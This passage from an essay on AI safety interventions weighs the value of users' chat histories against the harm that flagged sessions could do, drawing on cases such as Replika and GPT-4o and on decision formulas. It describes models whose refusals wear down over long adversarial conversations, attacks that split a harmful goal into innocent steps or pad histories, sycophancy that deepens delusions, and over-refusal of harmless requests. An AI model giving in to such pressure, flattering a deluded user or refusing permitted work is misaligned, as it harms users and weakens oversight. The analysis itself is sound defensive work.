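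A provider could use these boundaries to time its intervention. If a classifier flags something unrelated in the conversation during step 4, the provider can let the agent finish the switch or reverse it before pausing the session. But if the agent is about to send the records to an outside address, the safeguard should block that action immediately, because nobody can undo the leak.

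## What the accumulated history is worth, and when it raises the risk

Safe stopping points protect the hospital's records, but not the ten hours of conversation in which the developer and her agent planned the work. If she loses that conversation, she can rebuild part of it by explaining the job again, which takes time. Other parts, such as an answer she never saved, can't be recovered. People who use a chatbot as a friend or partner can also suffer an emotional loss, sometimes even when every message survives.

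A provider may still have good reason to interrupt a long session. Some models that refuse a harmful request at first give in under pressure, and a chatbot that keeps agreeing with a deluded user may make the delusion worse.

Only two of the four well-documented losses in the table clearly resulted from safety measures. The other two still show what people lose when a history, or the model that reads it, disappears.

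| Case | What users lost | Cause | Safety measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Cologne professor's ChatGPT account | The whole chat history | A setting he changed himself | No |
| Replika, February 2023 | Erotic roleplay | A regulator's concern about minors | Yes |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 and February 2026 | The model, but not the chats | Replacement by newer models | Mainly no |
| Character.AI, November 2025 | Open-ended chat, for users under 18 | Lawsuits and regulators' questions | Yes |

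### Lost work

Marcel Bucher, a professor at the University of Cologne, lost two years of work, including grant applications and teaching materials, when he switched off ChatGPT's data consent option. According to the OECD's *Professor Loses Two Years of Academic Work After ChatGPT Data Deletion* (2026), this permanently deleted his chat history, without a warning or any way to recover it. Nature published the story as a career column in January 2026. Krammer (2026), in *'Your bot of choice is not a filing cabinet'*, sympathised with Bucher but thought the more important lesson was about how academics manage their data.

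Bucher could probably get some of the material back from other people. A funder keeps the applications it receives, and students may still have his handouts. Unfinished drafts are harder to replace if they existed only in the chats. He also lost the exchanges behind the finished documents, including any ideas he had tried and rejected. Better data management would have saved the documents, but he would still have lost the chats in which the model already had the project's context.

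The case is one man's account, so it can't be used to estimate how often safety measures cause such losses. But it shows what a banned user could lose if the provider refuses to export their data.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Chai, a companion app, limited the visible chat history to the most recent 14 days. Users could still talk to the same companion, but they objected that old conversations were more than records, because they liked to go back and resume them.

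Users can also keep every message and lose much of the history's value. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, old chats stayed in ChatGPT, but a different model now generated the replies. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English protest posts made under #keep4o over nine days. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, 27% described an emotional attachment, and 6% both. People who used it for work had learned its quirks and built prompts and routines around its answers. One called losing it without notice a "huge blow to business".

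OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days, so the loss was brief. The percentages are also shares of posts from only 381 accounts, and people who didn't mind the change had little reason to post.

### Replika's change in 2023

Replika is an AI companion app, and roughly half of its users treat their companion as a romantic partner. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika responded by tightening its age checks and removing erotic roleplay for all users worldwide, including adults. Companions that used to flirt back now replied "let's change the subject".

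*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the change. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. The total number of posts also roughly quadrupled, so the negative share rose less, from about 25% to 38%. Negativity did not rise in the same way in early 2022 or after another Replika update.

Posts that mentioned mental health problems went from 4 (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%). The share rose fivefold, but from a tiny base, and the most distressed users were probably the most likely to post. The software that sorted the posts also made mistakes. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that it had classified as sad and found that 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 linked it to the loss of the companion.

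On 24 March, seven weeks after the regulator's order, the company let users who had signed up before February return to the old version. To test how much such an offer helps, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of AI companions to imagine an update, then rate how much they would mourn on a 100-point scale.

| Imagined update | No way back | Option to return to the old version |
|---|---|---|
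| The companion becomes cold and rejecting | 51 | 39 |
| The companion stays the same | 8 | 16 |

Having the option to return to the earlier version reduced mourning after a bad update, but people still mourned far more than if nothing had changed. People may grieve less or more when the change is real and they have already spent seven weeks with the cold version.

Offering hope of a reversal can also backfire. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online companion communities, found that users who thought a change was reversible got stuck repeatedly trying to fix the companion. Users who had ended the relationship themselves showed more closure, though they may already have been readier to leave. A provider that doesn't intend to restore something should probably say so.

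### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 #keep4o posts written between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting peaked around the final retirement, not after the sudden removal in August. The notice gave people time to organise as well as prepare, and this time the loss was permanent.

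About 22,900 of the posts gave a reason for keeping the model. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to sort the reasons, with up to two per post. Trust or an ongoing relationship appeared in 37%, the model's style and the quality of its answers in 31%, and the lack of an equivalent replacement in 28%. Only 11% mentioned personalised support or a shared history of working together. That figure may understate how much people valued their history, because they still had their chats and so had less reason to mention them. Frequent posters also count for more in these percentages, since the average account wrote about ten posts.

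Do and colleagues classify the August removal of GPT-4o as product development, though OpenAI had also presented GPT-5 as an improvement on GPT-4o's "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which would make the attachment itself a safety problem. The protests could therefore be evidence of how much users had lost or of how dependent they had become, and for many users both may be true.

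Part of the anger was about having no choice. In Lai's sample, 52% of posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed" also made demands about rights, compared with about 15% of other posts. Only 31 posts used these words, so the exact percentage is unreliable, but the pattern fits *"Death" of a Chatbot*, where endings were calmer when users had made the decision themselves.

### Character.AI's staged ending

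Character.AI lets people chat with AI characters, many of them made by other users. On 29 October 2025, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the company faced questions from regulators and several lawsuits, at least one connected to a teenager's suicide. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that about 10% of the app's 20 million users, or roughly two million people, were minors.

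The company phased in the ban by limiting minors to two hours of chat a day, and it planned to lower the limit over the following weeks. According to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*, minors could still review their old chats after the ban. Character.AI later offered them Stories, in which they make choices in a structured plot. YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens* reported the company's promise that Stories would not reuse sensitive content from the old chats. Teenagers could therefore still read sensitive content that the company was keeping from the model.

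Some supporters of the ban still worried about how it would end these relationships. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the plaintiffs, called it a "good first step" but said the company had not addressed the possible psychological effect of suddenly disabling access. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reported that a UC Berkeley bioethics professor feared some children might harm themselves and had asked the state to issue a public warning. The article also described a 14-year-old boy in Florida who had fallen in love with a chatbot and became despondent when his mother took away his phone. After his death, she interpreted his state as a mix of withdrawal and grief. His case can equally support ending such relationships and ending them slowly.

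Some evidence supports ending access gradually. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which warning people before an immersive AI interaction ended made them feel less loss than a sudden ending did, especially if they were strongly attached. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) describes users who supported stronger protection for minors but thought abrupt, total bans harmed supportive uses. They wanted alternatives and time to adjust. Neither result shows that four weeks was long enough. Researchers would have to compare Character.AI's teenagers with similar teenagers who lost access overnight to find out.

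Age limits can also drive away people who might have been allowed to stay. One user in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* stopped using a platform that had put them in a restricted mode and asked them to verify their face, because they didn't want to risk exposing personal information.

### Thirty disruptions compared

Do and colleagues looked for common patterns in 30 cases, from February 2023 to May 2026, in which a company changed or ended people's relationships with an AI companion. Safety or regulation was a reason in 15 cases, and commercial or organisational reasons applied in 11. The safety category is broad and includes a case in which Character.AI removed characters because of copyright claims.

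For 19 of the cases, the researchers analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. They used communities about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for wider trends. Expressions of anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts and grief increased immediately after the changes. The increases tended to be larger when a change cut off the ways people related to the companion and when the company gave them little help with the transition.

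These results measure what communities wrote, so they can't show how many people became ill. Distress may also seem to rise if the same upset people post more often. Do and colleagues included a change only if users had lost access completely or there was already evidence of a negative reaction. Their sample can help explain which disruptions hurt most, but not how often an ordinary update upsets people.

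### Refusals that wear down

In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. The company then acknowledged that its safeguards were more reliable in short conversations than in long ones, and said that parts of a model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew.

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured a decline of this kind in three models that anyone can download. They chose two harmful requests, for specialised medical advice, such as drug doses, and for information about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the same goal. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, labelled every reply as safe or unsafe.

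In the short conversations, the model wrote two alternative replies at each step and the simulated user wrote two follow-ups to each of those, forming a tree. Each tree contained 2,048 complete conversations, and the researchers built ten trees for every model and request. The number of branches grows too fast to do this for long conversations, so for those they ran 2,500 separate conversations per model and request. Depth counts messages from both sides, so depth 11 is the model's sixth reply and depth 101 is its 51st. The table gives the share of replies that Llama Guard labelled safe.

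| Model and request | 1st reply | 6th reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Averaged over the six rows, the share of safe replies fell by 47 percentage points between the first and sixth replies, and by only another 19 points over the next 45 replies. A limit on session length would have to be extremely short to prevent most of this decline.

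In these tests, later replies were more dangerous than earlier ones, which is a different problem from the way false alarms add up. If every reply had the same 4% chance of being unsafe, about 88% of conversations would contain an unsafe reply by the 51st, but the 51st reply would be no more dangerous than the first.

Salmani and Lewis caution that their results don't show that length alone causes the decline. Longer conversations also contained more demands from the user and more earlier answers from the model, and any of these could have contributed. One sign that history matters is that after about 15 to 20 replies, the model's replies kept getting less safe even though the simulated user's messages generally became milder. Perhaps the model was building on concessions it had already made. But a classifier would also rate a message like "and what is the next step?" as mild, even if the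 next step is dangerous.

The figures also depend on one classifier, which may have rated a late reply more harshly because of the conversation around it. The researchers tested only two requests, and they tested the models without the extra classifiers that a provider runs around its own products. The study shows that such a decline can happen, but not how common it is.

It also doesn't show that a long history of honest work weakens a model's refusals. The simulated user pressed for something harmful throughout, but the developer spent 139 turns on patient records before she asked for an attack. To learn about sessions like hers, researchers would need to test the same harmful request after fifty turns of ordinary work.

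### Delusional spirals

A deluded user may want only agreement, and so ask for nothing that a classifier would call harmful. Wong's *The Chatbot-Delusion Crisis* mentions a lawsuit against OpenAI that describes one manic user sending 1,460 messages in 48 hours, or about one every two minutes.

Wong describes an MIT study of how such conversations develop. The researchers started from 18 publicly reported cases in which someone's symptoms of psychosis, depression, anorexia or another condition had worsened in conversation with a chatbot. They had chatbots play users like these in more than 2,000 simulated scenarios. A team member with a background in psychology checked a random sample for plausibility, and another AI model sorted the conversations by the kind of harm. The simulations can help identify situations in which a chatbot makes things worse, but they can't show how often those situations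 occur, because the team chose cases that had gone badly and a simulated patient may not react as a real one would.

A simple calculation shows how constant agreement could mislead even someone who reasons carefully. Suppose a user gives his theory a 5% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 19. He assumes that the chatbot agrees with true theories 90% of the time and with false ones 50% of the time. Each time it agrees, he should multiply his odds by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. After ten agreements, the odds are:

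1/19 × 1.8¹⁰ ≈ 18.8

He is now about 95% sure. His arithmetic is correct, but the chatbot in this example agrees with everything, so its agreement was never evidence. He has also counted one opinion ten times, as if it came from ten different people.

The history could make this worse if each agreement makes the next one more likely. Salmani and Lewis cite earlier research which found that models can adopt a user's position and keep it during a conversation. The model's training also matters. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, although users' old chats had not changed, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

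### The same history as work and as danger

By turn 140, the model has ten hours of evidence that the developer maintains the hospital's software, which is a good reason to help her. But an attacker with stolen code could spend ten hours on ordinary maintenance to create the same impression. One #keep4o post praised GPT-4o for "continuity, trust, and healing", but continuity also allows a chatbot to resume a delusional conversation from the night before.

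Safety systems need the history as well, because a user can split a harmful goal into innocent-looking steps. In tests by Guo and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, a small model, gave harmful help in 42% of cases when the goal was split, up from 1%. If the provider clears the history after each step, a monitor can't see how the steps fit together, but the user still has the answers from every step.

This makes it hard to call a history simply safe or unsafe. A history can also make a model too cautious, as in the ChatGPT sessions that kept refusing harmless images after one forbidden photograph.

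### What each remedy keeps

A provider can handle the user's copy of a conversation separately from the model's copy, which makes much of the conflict easier to manage.

| Remedy | What the user keeps | What the model keeps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh chat | The old chat, if the provider doesn't delete it | Saved memory, if any | The user has to explain everything again |
| Summary carried over | The old chat and the summary | The summary | It may omit a decision or repeat a concession |
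| Removal of selected turns | Everything else, and ideally a copy of those turns | Everything else | Someone has to find the right turns |
| Read-only archive | A readable record | Nothing | The user can't continue the conversation |
| Break reminder | Everything | Everything | The model's behaviour doesn't change |

Salmani and Lewis's figures suggest how a fresh chat would go, though they didn't test whether clearing or summarising the history restores safe behaviour. If the user starts again with the original request, the model reads the same text as the first time, so its reply should be safe 85% to 100% of the time. If the user then repeats the same pressure, that rate should fall to between 38% and 61% by the sixth reply. A reset would delay a determined user by a few minutes, while the developer would lose ten hours of context. A rule like Bing's old five-turn limit would repeat that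 loss again and again.

A fresh chat also resets only the model. The user who became 95% sure of his theory is still 95% sure, and he can now explain it more persuasively than he did the first time. Saved memory may even bring the theory into the new chat before he mentions it.

A summary could keep most of the value of the developer's session, depending on what goes into it. It should record that she says she maintains the software, that she asked for an attack at turn 140, and that the assistant has not provided one. It should also explain why the allergy module loads before the prescriptions module. If it instead said that she "is authorised to test attacks, and the assistant has agreed to help", the next model would receive a conclusion without the evidence for it. A model that has already started giving in to a user may be a poor choice for writing the summary, so a provider could use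 a separate model and let the user correct the facts.

Removing selected turns works best when the problem is in one place. The developer could delete turn 140 and keep the other 139. In the conversations that Salmani and Lewis generated, the user pursued the harmful goal in every message, so there was almost nothing to save. Delusional conversations are even harder to repair this way, because a theory that grew over four months may appear in the user's questions about work, family and sleep.

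To compare these remedies directly, researchers could stop each conversation at the model's 51st reply and make several copies of it. One copy would continue unchanged, one would start afresh, and others would continue from a summary or without the replies in which the model had given in. The user would then send the same next message in every copy. If the summary led to as many unsafe replies as the full history, it would have carried the problem over. The researchers should also ask the model about facts from earlier in the conversation, to measure how much useful context each remedy had destroyed.

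A read-only archive, like the one Character.AI left its teenage users, avoids some of this uncertainty because the model doesn't read it. It would also have saved nearly everything Bucher lost. Lai recommends archives and optional access to old models to make an ending less harmful. But an archive doesn't prevent someone from continuing elsewhere. Do and colleagues cite a study of 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed, who often tried to recreate their companions on other platforms. A user can do this by pasting an archive into a new chatbot, which is helpful for someone with an unfinished grant application but risky for someone with a delusion.

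Break reminders destroy nothing, because they leave the model's context unchanged. They may help someone who has lost track of time, but they don't remove any risk that the context creates. California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Three hours is a long time in an intense conversation. At the rate described in the lawsuit against OpenAI, a user would send about 91 messages between reminders, while the models that Salmani and Lewis tested had lost about half their safe replies by the sixth message.

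A provider could instead show a reminder when a conversation starts to look obsessive, however long it has lasted. That would need a classifier, which would make mistakes. But a mistaken reminder wastes a few seconds, so the provider could accept far more false alarms than if each one cleared the history.

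## Weighing lost context against prevented harm

A provider choosing between a mild intervention, such as a break reminder, and a drastic one, such as clearing the history, has to compare what each would destroy with the harm it would prevent. A short formula can make this comparison, but most of its inputs are guesses.

### A rule for choosing a response

Once a classifier has flagged a session, the provider can lose in two ways. If the session is harmful, some of the harm may get past the response. If it is harmless, the response damages a legitimate user's work. The expected loss adds the two together, each weighted by its probability:

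q(1 − e)H + (1 − q)(dV + c)

Here q is the chance that the flagged session is harmful, H is the harm it would do if nobody intervened, and e is the share of that harm the response prevents. V is the value of the accumulated context, d is the share of that value the response destroys, and c is the friction, such as the time a user spends working out what happened. The provider should choose the response with the lowest expected loss.

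Suppose q is 1%, since most flagged sessions are harmless, and the developer's context is worth $600 (ten hours at $60 an hour). These numbers are invented, as are the others.

| Response | Harm prevented (e) | Context destroyed (d) | Friction (c) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination | 90% | 80% | $5 | 0.001H + $480.15 |
| Fallback | 80% | 5% | $5 | 0.002H + $34.65 |

Termination costs $445.50 more than fallback in damage to legitimate users and prevents 0.001H more harm, so it is better only if H exceeds $445,500. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.01H, so fallback is better than doing nothing once H exceeds about $4,300.

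Now suppose the provider gives the developer a full export and a summary she can carry into a new session, so that termination destroys only 10% of the context. The threshold for ending the session falls from $445,500 to $29,700. With a possible harm of $100,000, the provider can now justify ending the session, when before it should only have switched models. People who want strict safeguards therefore have their own reason to care about exports and saved states, because these lower the level of possible harm that justifies a strong response.

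The thresholds also depend heavily on q. If it is 5% instead of 1%, the original threshold for termination falls to $85,500.

Judges face a similar choice when someone asks for a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies until a trial decides the case. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, wrote that the judge should minimise the harm from a mistaken ruling. Under his formula, the judge grants the injunction if P × Hp exceeds (1 − P) × Hd, where P is the chance that refusing would be wrong, Hp is the irreparable harm from wrongly refusing, and Hd is the irreparable harm from wrongly granting.

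*Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure* called Posner's efforts to quantify procedure "an abomination in theory and practice" and argued against any further attempts. The objection has some force here too, because nobody can measure H for a request at turn 140, and a figure like $445,500 looks far more exact than it is. But a provider that ends sessions automatically has already traded lost context against prevented harm, even if nobody wrote the trade-off down. The formula is useful mainly for identifying which guess the decision depends on.

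### The extra cost of an irreversible act

In the formula, the provider decides once, with the information it has now. It will often know more in an hour, so the formula understates the downside of acts that can't be undone.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to logging. If the authorities expect to learn more about the forest's value, they have an extra reason not to log it now, because they would lose the chance to act on what they learn. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

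Economists call this extra cost option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets it out in a model with two periods. In the notation of a session, it is:

E[max(keep, delete)] − max(E[keep], E[delete])

The part before the minus sign is the average result if the provider waits, learns the truth and then picks the better option. The part after it is the result if the provider picks now, using averages. The difference is never negative, because the provider can always ignore what it learns. However, waiting helps only if new information arrives while the provider still has the session.

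Suppose the provider is considering deleting the developer's history so that no attacker can resume from it. Keeping a harmful history would lead to $100,000 of harm, and there is a 1% chance that this one is harmful, so the expected loss from keeping it is $1,000. Deleting a harmless history would lose $600, and there is a 99% chance that this one is harmless, so the expected loss from deleting it is $594. If the provider had to decide now, it should delete the history. But if a reviewer can establish tomorrow whether the history is harmful, the provider can lock it overnight and delete it only if it is. This avoids both losses, apart from the cost of the delay. The option value is therefore $594, the most the provider should be willing to lose by waiting.

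People seem to follow this logic to some extent. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996), subjects who expected more information before their later choices committed themselves less at the start. The 1974 results hold for all-or-nothing choices such as deletion, but not for every choice that comes in degrees.

Option value doesn't always favour the user, because both choices can be partly irreversible. Sunstein (2008) shows this for climate policy in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*. Greenhouse gases can stay in the air for centuries, but a country that spends heavily on cutting emissions can't get that money back either. A provider has the same problem, since nobody can restore deleted work without a copy or make a user forget a working recipe for a weapon. Option value therefore favours withholding the answer while keeping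 the history, which prevents both losses until the provider knows more.

Even that causes some loss. Sunstein points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time only runs forwards. The developer won't get back an hour she spends waiting. But he also warns against protecting everything that can't be replaced. Losing a wisdom tooth or a four-message chat about soup is permanent, but neither loss justifies special precautions.

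Sunstein describes another sense of irreversibility that is hard to fit into the formula. People who mourn an extinct species mourn the loss of something unique, and a sum of money doesn't express what they valued. Someone who has confided in an AI companion for a year might feel the same about losing it. In such cases, the provider could leave V out and choose the least destructive response that prevents enough harm.

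### When a pause beats acting at once

A pause holds back the flagged answer, saves the whole session and sends the case to a reviewer. If the reviewer judges the session harmful, the provider ends it, and otherwise the session continues. Let s be the share of harmful sessions that the reviewer catches, r the share of harmless ones that the reviewer wrongly condemns, and w the cost of the wait to a legitimate user. With e, d and c taking their values for termination, the expected loss is:

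q(1 − se)H + (1 − q)[w + r(dV + c)]

Suppose the reviewer catches 95% of harmful sessions, wrongly judges 5% of harmless ones to be harmful, and takes 20 minutes, which costs the developer $20. The expected loss from the pause is then 0.00145H + $43.81. This is lower than the expected loss from fallback when H is above $16,650, and lower than that from immediate termination when H is below about $970,000. For a possible harm of $100,000, the expected losses are about $189 for the pause, $235 for fallback and $580 for termination.

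In the $100,000 case, the pause is better than fallback only if the review takes less than about 66 minutes. Even with a reviewer who never made a mistake, the limit would be about two and a quarter hours. Anthropic's target of seven business days for applications to its cyber programme is reasonable for vetting a company, but a review that slow would be useless during a session. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* gives the equivalent rule for business, which is to invest only when the cost of deferring a project exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

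Doctors make this kind of decision when they choose between leaving a patient alone, ordering a test and starting treatment. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two cut-offs for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower cut-off, test only between the two, and treat without testing above the higher one, because there the result isn't worth the risk of the test.

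The same approach gives cut-offs for choosing a response to a flagged session. The table shows which of four responses is best at each probability that the session is harmful, using the invented numbers above.

| Possible harm | Carry on | Fallback | Pause | Terminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | Below 0.4% | 0.4% to 1.7% | 1.7% to 49% | Above 49% |
| $100,000 | Below 0.04% | 0.04% to 0.17% | 0.17% to 8.9% | Above 8.9% |
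| $10 million | Below 0.0004% | 0.0004% to 0.0017% | 0.0017% to 0.1% | Above 0.1% |

For any given level of harm, the best response gets stronger as the evidence gets stronger. A provider that can only continue or terminate a session has to choose one of those extremes even when an intermediate response would be better.

A review is worth doing only if its result could change the decision. The US National Academies give the example of an exercise test that puts the probability of disease at 98% if the result is abnormal and 76% if normal. Many doctors would skip the test, since they would make the same decision either way. A reviewer who saw only the developer's message at turn 140 would be in a similar position, because an attacker could have typed the same words. The reviewer needs new information, such as the history of the session or proof that the hospital has authorised the developer's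 test. OECD's *Quasi-option value* makes the general point that delaying a decision has no benefit if the uncertainty can't be resolved.

Many classifiers produce a score, and reducing it to a yes-or-no flag can also discard useful information. Mungan argues in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that treating a graded test result as a simple yes or no leads doctors to test too little. A provider that keeps only the flag may likewise pause too few sessions.

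### How attackers could exploit the rule

The rule becomes more lenient as V grows, which gives attackers a reason to build long histories. If someone fills a session with $6,000 worth of ordinary work, termination is better than fallback only when H exceeds about $4.5 million, ten times the earlier figure.

The best reply is to save the work but still let the provider end the session. If termination and fallback destroy the same share of the context, V cancels out of the comparison and a long history doesn't lead to more lenient treatment. Where the provider can't save the work, it could use an average V for everyone, so that users gain nothing by padding their sessions. This would be unfair to users with unusually valuable sessions, including the developer, but harder to exploit.

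History can still count as evidence about q if it is hard to fake. Anthropic says it is factoring "a range of account trust signals" into its safeguards. An attacker can buy or steal a trusted account, so these signals should reduce suspicion without removing it. They should also carry less weight when the next step is irreversible.

Reversible responses also encourage repeated attempts. Suppose fallback stops an attacker 80% of the time, termination stops him 90% of the time, and he tries five times with the same chance on each. Fallback would stop all five attempts only 33% of the time, and termination 59%, even though he has to open a new chat or account after each failure. Persistence therefore justifies stronger action, because it widens the gap between the two responses from 10 to 26 percentage points and lowers the threshold for termination from $445,500 to about $170,000.

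Rather than start with the strongest action, the provider can restore the developer's work while keeping a record of the flags, and raise q only when a user makes several distinct attempts. If an old log file sets off the same classifier on ten consecutive turns, the last nine flags add almost no information.

Restoring a session shouldn't restore its old permissions. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026), which deals with groups of AI agents, proposes that a function restarted after an intervention should need new authorisation under the current safety rules. If the developer's agent had permission to change the hospital's database before a pause, it should ask again afterwards.

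### Catastrophes, companies and guilty users

When H is large enough, V no longer affects the decision. If a flagged session has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in harm, termination prevents $1 million more in expected harm than fallback does, which outweighs the loss of any ten-hour coding project.

But the 1% in the example is the chance of any misuse, and very little misuse is catastrophic. If one flagged session in 100 million would lead to a $10 billion disaster, the expected harm is $100 per session. Termination would prevent $10 more harm than fallback, at a cost of about $450 to legitimate users. If one in a million would, termination would prevent $1,000 more harm and be worth it. Nobody knows the true rate, and new dangers have no record from which to estimate it.

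This uncertainty is a good reason to prevent more of the harm, but not to destroy more of the work. Deleting the allergy module would not stop anyone from making a pathogen. Anthropic cited the risk of catastrophe to justify Fable 5's broad biology safeguards at launch, but flagged users kept their conversations.

The policy still had drawbacks. Anthropic itself points out that the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic components of snake venom. A classifier could easily mistake such research for an attempt to make a poison.

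A provider that doesn't trust its estimate of H can set limits instead of adding up losses. *From Emergence to Reversibility* sets a ceiling on the risk of a prohibited effect and a floor for useful service, and limits the choice to interventions that satisfy both. The provider then can't accept a risk above the ceiling because V is large, or shut everything down because H is large if a narrower response would also meet the ceiling. Someone still has to choose the ceiling and the floor, and sometimes no available response will satisfy both.

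The formula also includes losses that the provider may not bear. Suppose a company pays for half of any harm, through lawsuits and bad publicity, but for only a tenth of the damage to wrongly flagged users. Termination then becomes worthwhile for the company when the harm would be $89,100, instead of $445,500. The company can also have too little incentive to terminate if the victims of misuse are strangers who can't trace the harm back to it.

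Competition gives companies a small incentive to avoid ending harmless sessions, since a user who loses ten hours of work may move to another provider. However, users can't easily compare how often companies make this mistake. Publishing that rate, with an estimate of the work lost, would make the losses harder to ignore. Compensating users for proven mistakes would do more, because the company would then lose money too.

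Finally, the formula gives no weight to the work of a user who did misuse the system. The omission matters little at q = 1%, where counting all of that work would raise the threshold for termination from $445,500 to $450,000. At q = 90%, it would raise the threshold from $500 to $5,000.

Some of the work deserves more weight than the rest. A fraudster has no claim to his list of victims, but a hospital needs its allergy module even if the developer who wrote it turns out to be malicious. In that case, the provider could end her access and release the files to the hospital.

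### Proportionate remedies

Social networks have faced a version of this problem for much longer. In *Content Moderation Remedies* (2021), the law professor Eric Goldman argues that online services too often consider only whether to remove something or leave it alone. When a doctored video of the US politician Nancy Pelosi spread in 2019, YouTube removed it, Twitter left it up, and Facebook left it up with a warning. Goldman lists dozens of remedies, including editing out the offending part, suspending an account's ability to post while keeping its contents readable, and reducing the quality of service. Each closely resembles a possible response to a flagged AI session.

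Goldman thinks a remedy should be no harsher than the violation requires and should depend on how confident the service is that a violation occurred. If the service suspects a violation but can't prove it, a milder remedy does less damage when the suspicion is wrong and allows time for more facts to emerge. It also gives less power to people who make false accusations to get someone else removed.

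Goldman treats severity and confidence separately, whereas the formula combines them into expected harm, so a 1% chance of a $10 million harm counts almost the same as a certain harm of $100,000. He compares a remedy under uncertainty to a preliminary injunction. Option value supports keeping the two separate. When the chance of harm is 1%, the provider still has a lot to learn, so it should avoid irreversible steps that it would have no reason to delay if the harm were certain.

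He also prefers acting against one item to acting against an account, because this limits unexpected damage. Some services can't be that precise. A domain name registrar, for example, can't remove one page from a customer's website, only disable the whole domain. An AI company whose business customer doesn't label its users may likewise be unable to act against a single user.

Some of his remedies don't transfer to AI. A warning label lets readers judge a misleading video, but it won't stop anyone from running attack code. Taking down a public post limits how many more people see it, whereas a private answer may do its damage as soon as one person reads it. An AI provider therefore has more reason to hold back a dangerous answer than a social network has to delay a post.

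The table compares the five families of response on the points that matter for proportionality.

| Response | Usual trigger | What it stops | What a legitimate user loses | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard termination | Sustained abuse, or signals across an account | Further use of that chat or account | The model's context, and sometimes chats, memory and other services | The user, if the chat allows branching; only the provider after a ban |
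| Soft refusal | The model's training or a classifier | One answer | That answer, and sometimes later ones | The user, by rewording or removing the flagged turn |
| Partial redaction | A filter that finds an offending passage | The spread or use of that passage | The removed text, and time if nobody announces the cut | Whoever holds the original |
| Fallback | A classifier for dangerous subjects | Help beyond the weaker model's abilities | Some quality, consistency and earlier reasoning | The user, though the model may switch again |
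| Blocking an action | A check on an agent's next step | That step, before it runs | Usually a retry, but sometimes a half-finished job | The user, by approving the step; earlier steps need a rollback |

### A ladder from questions to closure

Goldman borrows a model from the criminologist John Braithwaite, who pictures sanctions as a pyramid. A regulator starts at the base with dialogue, even in serious cases, and moves up to harsher measures only when milder ones fail. This works if the regulator and the offender will keep dealing with each other, so it works badly against someone who wants to do harm once and disappear, or who can return under a new name.

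A ladder for AI sessions therefore needs a way to skip steps. It also needs a way back down, or a single false positive could leave a user stuck on a high step. One possible version follows.

| Step | Evidence needed to enter | How it ends | What stays intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask | The request has both innocent and harmful readings | The user's answer fits the rest of the session | Everything |
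| 2. Narrow the answer or use a weaker model | A classifier flag that the user's answer doesn't resolve | The next unrelated request returns to the original model | The full history, with the flagged turn set aside |
| 3. Pause | Several distinct flags, or one that involves an irreversible act | A reviewer clears the session, or an hour passes and it resumes on a weaker model with the flagged act still blocked | A saved copy of the messages, reasoning and files |
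| 4. Make the session read-only | A reviewer finds misuse likely | An appeal succeeds or a fixed term expires | A readable record and an export without the dangerous passages |
| 5. Close the account | A reviewer confirms serious misuse, or misuse continues after step 4 | An appeal succeeds | A sealed copy until the time for appeal runs out, and an export of harmless work |

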